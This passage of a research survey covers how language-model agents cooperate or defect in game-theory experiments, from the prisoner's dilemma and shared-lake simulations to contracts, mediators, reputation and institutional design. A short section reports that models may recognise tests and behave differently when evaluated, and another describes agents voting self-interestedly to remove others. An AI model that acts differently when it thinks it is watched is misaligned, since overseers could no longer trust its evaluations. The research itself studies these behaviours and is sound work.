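Behaviour in the last round is more informative. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of its final rounds, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini's pattern resembles that of the selfish player in the model by Kreps and colleagues, who cooperates only while a good reputation is worth having. The experienced students in Embrey and colleagues' experiments also defected almost every time at the end, but many had stopped cooperating a round or two earlier.

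Part of the shift towards defection may come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models before and after this stage. Copies of each version played dilemmas for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before post-training, about 8 points after training on example answers, and about 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

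People cooperate more when they can see who has done what, but a longer record made these models cooperate less. Untrained models seemed to cooperate more than fully trained ones in a game where each player could pay to benefit two others. The untrained models paid 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 12 percent for the fully trained models. But the untrained models paid equally often when the benefit more than doubled, and choosing at random would give 50 percent, so they may have been guessing instead of cooperating.

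### A lake with five fishers

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of a common-pool resource. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if less than 5 tons remain. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent catches 15 tons, the remaining 25 tons grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake when they try to catch the same amount the next month.

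Piatti and colleagues counted a group as surviving if its resource lasted twelve months. They tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the fishing game and on versions with a pasture and a polluted river. Even groups of the best model survived in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and groups of small models usually exhausted the resource quickly. Groups did worse when they could not talk. Many models failed to work out how their catch would affect the lake in later months, so some of the overfishing was probably due to poor planning rather than selfishness.

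Groups kept the resource going significantly longer when a prompt based on universalisation told each agent that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish next month. The prompt also gave agents the sustainable catch, which many had failed to calculate, so the improvement could come from the moral idea, the arithmetic or both. In Ostrom's common-pool experiments, people also used their conversations to work out the best total themselves.

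### High-stakes dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories in which a bad decision could do serious harm. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) wrote the stories from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

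About a third of the stories are prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the others are games of chicken (the worst outcome comes when neither side gives way), stag hunts (cooperation is best for both but risky if the other side doesn't cooperate), and games where both sides need to pick the same option. Two copies of a model played each story once. The table shows the share of choices that were best for the players' combined payoff.

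| Model | Released | Prisoner's dilemmas | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 98% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 59% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | August 2025 | 49% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 9% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 8% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 2% | 35% |
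| Average of all 15 models | | 47% | 61% |

Not all of the other 39 percent of choices were selfish. Judging from the averages for each game, roughly a fifth of these failures came from stories where the two sides only had to pick the same option and didn't. In the prisoner's dilemmas, though, a failure means defection.

A model's age does not explain these differences, since the models at the top and bottom of the table came out in the same month. Gemini 3 Pro's low score fits its behaviour in Affonso's experiment, because the only round of a one-shot game is also the last. CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark described in the next section, also found that recent models mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas.

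### Comparisons with human data

A model could still be a useful stand-in for people if it made the same choices in the same situations. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models in repeated games, and none matched the human rate of cooperation. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues got the most encouraging result in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). They repeated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played two-person games once each against random opponents.

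Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points in these games, and mutual defection always paid 5. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 10. That makes 121 games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others even a selfish player should cooperate. Average cooperation over all the games was as follows:

| Players | Average cooperation | Pattern across the games |
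|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | A mixture of several types of player |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 40% | Close to people |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024) | 57% | Close to the Nash equilibrium |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) | 72% | Cooperated mostly when defecting could not earn more than 10 |

The averages for Llama and Qwen differ from the human average by 8 and 9 percentage points. Only a game-by-game comparison shows that Llama cooperated in roughly the same games as people, while Qwen followed the equilibrium.

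Llama's match with people also depended on how the researchers collected its answers. When they asked only for a label, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they guided the model through the reasoning step by step and used Qwen to discard illogical answers. They used the same final procedure for all three models, so the procedure alone does not produce human-like choices. But a good fit is less impressive if researchers refine the procedure while looking at the human results. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for games that people have not yet played, which will be a better test.

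*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examined individual behaviour as well as averages in a larger group. In the original experiment with people, each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network, and chose one action for all of them in each round. The researchers tried nine open models on a grid of 625 agents, each with four neighbours. They chose Llama 4 (April 2025) for the remaining tests because its average was closest to the human average, so its match to that average partly reflects how they chose it.

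Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell at first and then settled, as it had among people, but the agents differed less from one another than people did. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17 percentage points. For Llama 4, the average was 29 percent and the standard deviation 7 points. The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people, often more sharply. Among agents on the grid that had just defected, the relationship between their neighbours' cooperation and their own next move was the reverse of that in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made the group more varied but did not fix these responses.

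Such differences matter because very different groups can have the same average cooperation rate. Suppose ten players cooperate 40 percent of the time overall. Four might always cooperate and six never, or each might cooperate at random 40 percent of the time. Excluding three defectors would raise cooperation to 57 percent in the first case, while excluding any three players would leave the expected rate at 40 percent in the second. Someone who knew only the average could not predict what a rule for excluding defectors would do.

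### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Changing the incentives can also show what behavior lies behind an average. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) does this with a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability *p*.

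If every player pays 20, an equal share of the target, each keeps the other 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if 20 > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2. When *p* is 0, there is no disaster to prevent, so paying costs the player money and helps nobody. When people played this game in an earlier experiment, half of the groups reached the target when *p* was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1.

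Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, even at 10 percent. The fifth, Grok 4.20, paid far more than its share. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk. The researchers then removed emotive words such as "disaster" from the prompt, which made little difference to most of the models. Adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a larger effect, as the average payments show:

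| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, told own payoff matters | 10% risk, told own payoff matters | 90% risk, told own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

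Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk. Caution cannot explain paying when the risk is zero, although a very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to remove a 10 percent risk. Most of the models seem to have divided the target equally and paid their share without considering whether the target was worth reaching.

Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude, Gemini and GPT which plan would earn more at different levels of risk. The models mostly answered correctly but kept paying the same amounts in the game. A model that cooperates at 90 percent risk because it pays the same amount at every level would look public-spirited in a study with only one risk level.

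These are small or mid-priced models, the kind companies might use to run many agents. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are among the newest that researchers have tested in such games. Nobody seems to have published similar tests of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

### How many steps ahead

Level-k models measure strategic thinking more directly, by how many steps of reasoning a player takes. In a common test, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess without any strategy, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. People average about 37 because they reason to different depths.

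In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each size's guesses clustered on one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. Making the models' output more random spread their guesses more widely around those numbers but did not produce a human mix of levels. Larger models generally guessed lower, but the largest almost always guessed 44.

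Teo also ran the four-player public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used in 16 cities. Students in St. Gallen had reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average, regardless of model size. When Teo asked the largest model how it would respond to different contributions by the others, it raised its own by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token they gave, much like human conditional cooperators. So a model can give human-like answers to the strategy method without reducing its contributions over the rounds as people do. The largest model also kept contributing in a known final round. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection suggests that stronger models do reason back from a known ending, so this limit applies to the small models Teo tested, not to language models in general.

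### Stories, payoffs and wording

Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation varied widely between experiments. It contributed 94 percent of its tokens in the game with optional sanctions and cooperated in 84 percent of the high-stakes prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's games, which labeled the options with neutral letters, it cooperated in only 14 percent of choices after its opponent had cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent had defected.

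Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari were among the first to separate the effect of a game's payoffs from the effect of its story. In 2023 they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games with different payoffs, each with several stories, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story and showed little grasp of the payoffs, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both. As Teo notes, the experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have reacted less to the stories.

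Cobben and colleagues found that models cooperated in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas when they read a story without numbers. When models saw only the payoffs, with no story, they chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91 percent of the time. Adding the numbers to the story had a smaller effect, reducing choices that were best for the pair by about 11 percentage points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. The GPT-5 models were among the most affected, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed.

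People are sensitive to context too, as the Community Game experiments showed. But those experiments changed the game's name, which is a small change compared with adding a story about autonomous weapons, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

People and models differ more clearly when the game comes without a story. The Californian students who saw only options A and B still cooperated 23 to 60 percent of the time. People seem to bring everyday expectations into a bare game, whereas many models treat it like a textbook exercise with a known answer. Small models may not even understand a description of the game when they get one. In Teo's public goods games, the smaller Qwen models contributed more when the prompt described the game as competitive than when it described it as cooperative.

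It is unclear whether stories affect models by changing what they expect of their partner, as names seem to do for people. Researchers could find out by repeating Ellingsen and colleagues' test, in which a computer chose the partner's move.

### What a cooperative choice shows

These results are hard to apply to AI agents at work, partly because the games are famous. A model has probably been trained on many explanations of why rational players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and may repeat that answer without analysing the payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to avoid this by calling the actions "green" and "brown". Neutral labels help less if a model can recognise the game from its payoffs, which could be one reason why models defected so often when they were given only numbers.

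If the prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points, an agent that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is following instructions. The agents in the network experiment had such a goal, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs a long-run payoff to pursue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no goal, so o1-mini's free-riding is better evidence of what a model does by default. But behaviour under instructions may matter more to a company choosing a purchasing agent, because the company will give the agent instructions.

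Cooperation can also come from a lack of skill. In Huynh and colleagues' game, further contributions benefit no one once the group has reached its target. Grok 4.20, playing with five scripted partners who always contributed the maximum, still contributed an average of 16 units after that point. Qwen3-235B made the opposite mistake. It typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups nearly always missed the target narrowly and risked losing everything. A model that cooperates because it overlooks a chance to gain might stop cooperating once it becomes more capable.

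Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten of their models for signs of this, and it flagged only 0.34 percent of the samples. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The stories may also prompt good behaviour. When the options are to limit autonomous weapons or to race ahead, a model trained to be cautious about AI risks may pick the first without weighing the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues found that concern for AI safety appeared more often in the reasoning behind the better outcomes.

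### Measuring properties instead of playing more games

Some researchers in cooperative AI have concluded that further rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will teach us little about how advanced agents will behave. They propose to study the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, by finding out how each property affects what happens when agents interact and separately measuring how far a given agent has it. The GovSim researchers did the first kind of work when they used a universalisation prompt to change how agents reasoned and recorded whether the lake survived. A test of how well a model reasons about decision theory is an example of the second.

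The proposed properties fall into five groups:

| Group | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Will the agent pay a cost to help others? Does it dislike seeing others do better? |
| Understanding itself and others | Can it predict how another agent will respond, or judge whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitment | Does it keep a promise that has become costly? Can it deceive or threaten? |
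| Norms | Can it work out which norms apply, and does it follow them and help enforce them? |
| Strategy | Does it pursue goals consistently? Can others easily exploit it? |

The list includes properties that can be good or bad. For instance, an agent that can make credible commitments could use them to promise cooperation or to threaten harm. The list also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, which a single cooperation rate does not show. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated at high rates in their respective games, but Opus stopped cooperating with defectors, while Grok kept contributing when it could no longer help anyone.

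Measuring one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks for the same property, so the result depends less on a particular story, and some of those tasks may be harder to recognise as tests. Researchers can also see more easily whether a tendency persists as models become more capable. The approach would fail if the list of properties left out something important or defined it badly, and properties that look harmless separately might combine in unexpected ways. Simulated dilemmas would therefore still be useful for testing whether an agent's measured properties predict how a group of such agents will manage a lake.

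## Changing the rules under which agents meet

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents usually can't choose its customers' models or goals, but it can change how the agents interact, for instance by showing them one another's records or letting them sign contracts. A cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules of interaction that makes cooperation serve the agents' existing goals. The alternative is to train or instruct agents to be considerate, which helps only where developers and users choose to do it.

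*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms using the same models and games. One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma used so far, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### Four mechanisms in one dilemma

With repetition, the same two players meet again, so each can retaliate if the other defects. In this dilemma, cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half. With reputation, players meet a new partner every round but can see what that partner did before. A defector can then lose the cooperation of agents it has never met, much as a dishonest seller loses buyers who read reviews.

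A contract lets players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose two players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. The defector's 3 becomes 1, and the cooperator's 0 becomes 2:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, neither player pays.

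A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Players can still act for themselves. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Column delegates | Column defects | Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
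| **Row defects** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating earns at least as much as defecting in every column, and earns more if the other player delegates too. The mediator's condition is essential. If the mediator cooperated for everyone who delegated, a player who delegated alone would get 0 against a defector, so delegating would be no safer than cooperating.

### A theorem about what is possible

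Tewolde and colleagues proved one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game in which players choose once and simultaneously, and which has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. Each mechanism then creates a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players get the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, the theorem requires that another round be likely enough. Reputation also has to include the records of a partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn. Tewolde and colleagues proved a weaker result for the case where players see only what their current partner did. In that result, the threats that deter defection need not be credible.

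The proof adapts grim trigger. Players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all go back to the bad equilibrium.

With a mediator, the plan is to propose the conditional mediator described above, vote only for that design, and delegate if it wins. A player who refuses to delegate gets no more than they would get in the bad equilibrium, because the mediator then plays that equilibrium for everyone else. With a contract, each player who acts as planned collects from each of the others a payment larger than anyone could gain by deviating. These payments cancel out when everyone follows the plan.

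With reputation, all agents begin in good standing. An agent loses its standing if it defects against a partner in good standing, but keeps it if it defects against a known cheat. Agents need the longer records to tell these cases apart. Suppose agent A cheats B, and C then defects against A to punish it. If D sees only that C defected, D may treat C as a cheat, and C would have done better to leave the punishment to someone else.

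Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, as it does in an ordinary repeated game. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs, so signing has no effect if the other player refuses. Delegating to the mediator earns 1 against a defector, the same as defecting. The mechanisms therefore make a good equilibrium available, but players still face the problem of equilibrium selection.

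Tewolde and colleagues leave out non-binding conversation because defecting remains dominant however much the players talk. Yet in Ostrom's common-pool experiments, conversation brought people with 10 tokens close to the best possible result. A proof about selfish players is therefore a poor guide to which mechanisms work best in practice, even for agents instructed to be selfish.

### Six models under each set of rules

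The benchmark compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four main dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand money to a partner who may keep the proceeds. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own points and used neutral labels for the actions. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

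In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another. The models were given this probability and a record of the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of and played under the winning one.

In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

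| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
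| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as their instructions implied they should. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its choices outside the public goods game.

Contracts most clearly outperformed the alternatives in the public goods game, probably because a contract, like a fine, can penalise only free-riders. Models were also good at writing contracts for this game, with 94 percent of their proposals making contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. A group needs only one good proposal if its members recognise it when they vote. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts.

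However, a higher average doesn't mean that every participant gained equally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. That result varied widely between trials, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available. An agent can lose points by agreeing to a bad contract even if the contract raises the group's total.

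### What happens when users copy successful agents

These averages assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, users may switch to the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard way to model how successful strategies spread. At each step, a model's new share of the population is proportional to

old share × e^(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population).

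Suppose half the agents in a single-round prisoner's dilemma cooperate and half defect. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2, so after one step the cooperators' share falls from 50 to 47.5 percent. It keeps falling because defectors always earn 1 point more.

Now suppose the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, and half the agents use grim trigger while half always defect. Grim trigger averages 1.4 points per round and constant defection 1.2, so the share using grim trigger rises to 50.5 percent. Grim trigger's advantage then grows because its users meet one another more often.

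After 1,000 such steps, the scores in the experiment had moved in opposite directions:

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues did not calculate this for reputation, because results under reputation depend on more than how well each model does against each of the others. With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Under the mechanisms, the agents that cooperated reliably with one another earned more and spread.

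This is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will always favour ruthless agents, but the result depends on the initial mix of agents. In the grim trigger example, cooperation spreads only if more than a quarter of the agents start out using grim trigger. The simulation also selected only among six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new one trained to exploit the others.

### Why reputation lagged

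Reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gain, although according to the theorem it should have worked. The usual practical problems of reputation cannot explain the result, because each agent kept the same identifying number throughout and nobody could hide or falsify a record.

A model acting as a judge classified the reasons that agents gave for their choices. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended or how they would act in 58 percent of their reasoning, much more than under any other mechanism. They hardly ever mentioned conforming to a social norm under any mechanism. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they did not reliably reward good records. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This difference may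 partly reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round, the only round in which nobody has a record.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests, as one explanation, that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the histories they saw. A selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if it expects future partners to treat it better for having done so, and to expect that, it has to know how they will interpret its record. In Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, merchants shared a rule about whom to boycott, so a merchant's agent could predict that he would be boycotted if he cheated.

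Tewolde also suggests that reputation is harder to understand than the other mechanisms. A contract states directly how the payoffs change, whereas an agent has to interpret the many details in a long history. This fits the finding that adding the records of past partners lowered scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to raise scores.

The benchmark also includes a stag hunt, which helps separate these explanations. Each player wants to cooperate if the partner will, so a record is useful simply for predicting the partner. With reputation, the models averaged 4.9 to 5.0 out of a possible 5 points, higher than with any other mechanism and well above the 3.7 they got without a mechanism. They could evidently use histories when they only needed to predict a partner, but they seem to have had more trouble when cooperation depended on how later partners would judge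 them.

People handle this better, at least in some experiments. In Camera and Casari's study, people cooperated more often with new partners who had cooperated with someone else. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and others in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But in that experiment, indirect reciprocity meant that people who had received help passed it on to someone else, which doesn't require reading anyone's record. People don't make full use of long histories either. Milinski and others found that people mostly judge someone by whether that person helped, without considering who the other party was.

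Reputation can work much better when agents comment on each other's conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a donation game, where one agent can give something up so that another gains more. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not return the favour. Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8 and 36 percent of the time. When the recipient told the whole group what the donor had done and commented on it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, donors gave between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

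Zhu and colleagues also replaced the comments with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when nobody told the agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Telling them helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did with full comments. This is fairly direct evidence that agents need a shared way of judging conduct as well as information about it. The gossip seems to have provided that shared way by including a judgement in each report.

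Even when two agents always defected and used gossip to praise each other and slander the rest, most models earned more than those two, because they checked the reports against their own experience. With gossip, reasoning models still mostly defected in games with a known last round, as backward induction predicts.

### Agents that govern a shared lake

CoopEval gives agents rules for a short encounter. Other simulations have agents share a common-pool resource and make or enforce rules over many rounds, as the communities Ostrom studied did. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, simulates a fishery based partly on Ostrom's design principles. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, see how well others were doing and imitate them, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. They didn't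 see the formulas that determined their catch, so they had to learn from results.

Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with simple programs instead of language models. When they removed punishment after round 15, the programs exhausted the fishery sooner. The researchers then tested seven language models, giving some agents selfish beliefs at the start, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and others altruistic ones.

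Groups of larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic beliefs when fish grew back slowly. But altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes caught so little that a member starved when fish grew back quickly.

To find out what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both. They tested this on three models, and a run ended after 50 rounds, when the fishery collapsed or when the first agent starved:

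| What agents could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
| Imitate only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote on a shared rule only | 27.1 rounds |
| Vote only, starting with selfish beliefs | 38.2 rounds |

Imitation alone helped little, probably because the most successful fisher in the short run may be the one overfishing. A shared rule, like the agreements in Ostrom's experiments, gives everyone the same idea of how much is too much. But results varied widely by model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

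Gupta's agents wrote their rules in ordinary language and had to enforce them themselves. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write laws as short computer programs, which take effect automatically if a majority approves. Five agents share a version of the GovSim lake, and each needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition.

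When the lake could support everyone, no member starved in 52.5 percent of groups without laws and 75 percent of groups with them. The difference is promising but not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could provide only 28 units a round for agents who needed 35, no group survived intact without laws, and only 1 in 40 did with them.

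The agents proposed laws that could have saved most of the group by removing a member, but rarely passed them. Across the standard runs, 35 percent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 percent of laws that would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot. Self-interest was part of the reason. One Qwen model voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they would remove another agent, but 3 percent when they would remove the model itself.

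In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on the same removal law under different starting conditions. The law won 8 percent of votes when a preview named the agent who would be removed and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The same agents can therefore adopt very different rules depending on how a voting procedure presents the consequences.

A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival in the shrinking lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. It worked better than removal in that ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, though the agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve. Letting agents reason at length raised survival by the same amount, but every successful group removed at least one member.

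### The case for designing institutions

In the 2026 paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that developers should study the rules of agent groups as carefully as they study individual models. Agents already share codebases, databases and computing power, which they can overuse as herders overuse a pasture. The researchers recommend testing a model together with the institution it will work in. The tests would also check whether agents can understand a sanction, whether it is proportionate, and whether anyone can reverse it after a mistake.

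In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose writing an institution down as a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how the system records evidence. A monitor would apply these rules while the agents work. The graph is meant to make compliance the most profitable choice, instead of relying on an instruction that an agent might ignore. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), compares enforceable rules of this kind with a prohibition written in the prompt.

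*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers seven principles, such as requiring contributions from those who benefit, letting agents contest decisions and keeping people in charge of a group's goals. For example, AI agents can write scientific papers much faster than anyone can review them, so Törnberg suggests that whoever runs such an agent should earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. This would make reviewing harder to avoid, but agents might write superficial reviews to collect credits. Somebody would then have to review the reviews, which is again a second-order free-riding problem.

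Most of this work consists of proposals, and lessons from human institutions may not transfer. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that Ostrom's principles assume members of a community already share fairly stable values, but agents from different developers may not. Törnberg therefore recommends experiments that put matching populations of agents under different rules, and describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, as a place to try this.

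### Where each mechanism breaks

Contracts need someone who can tell what the players did and make defectors pay. Suppose a lone defector has to pay 2 but gets caught only with probability *q*. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2*q* on average, so cooperation remains the better choice only if *q* is above 1/2. A payment of 4 would lower that threshold to 1/4, but, as with the herders' fines, an innocent player punished by mistake would lose more. The cooperator must also value the payment enough to make up for the harm, which is plausible for a late delivery but less so for a leaked secret.

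A mediator has to detect which agents have delegated and do exactly what it announced. In CoopEval, the experimenters' software carried out the winning plan, so agents had no reason to doubt that it would be followed. An agent on a commercial platform may have to trust a mediator whose owner profits from one side of the deal. If the agent suspects that the mediator will cooperate on its behalf while the other side defects, it does better to defect.

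Repetition and reputation depend on stable identities. Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or rename agents, which weakens both reputations and penalties. Suppose agents in the running dilemma trust newcomers, and a cheat opens a new account before every round at a cost of *f*. It earns 3 − *f* per round from cooperators, compared with 2 for cooperating honestly, so cheating earns more whenever *f* is less than 1. Agents could protect themselves by defecting against all newcomers, but honest newcomers would then get at most 1 in their first round.

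One remedy is to attach reputations to something harder to replace than an account. Törnberg proposes holding the people or organisations behind an agent responsible and keeping records of its actions and the model it runs on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* describes a system in which a central body, such as a government, issues IDs for agents. Agents could then refuse to deal with others that have no ID or a bad history.

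All these arrangements also depend on whoever controls the setting. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that there may be no such controller, or that the controller may not want to promote cooperation. For example, a marketplace that earns a fee on every sale may be reluctant to exclude a dishonest agent that sells a lot.

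## Building agents that recognise and keep norms

The mechanisms in the last section change what an agent earns from each choice, but developers can also change the agent itself. They can help it find out which norms apply, give it a goal that includes other people's payoffs, or alter how it reasons about agents like itself. All of these can produce cooperation. But people cooperate largely by following shared rules, and they change their behaviour when the rules change. An agent that has been made more cooperative won't necessarily adapt in the same way.

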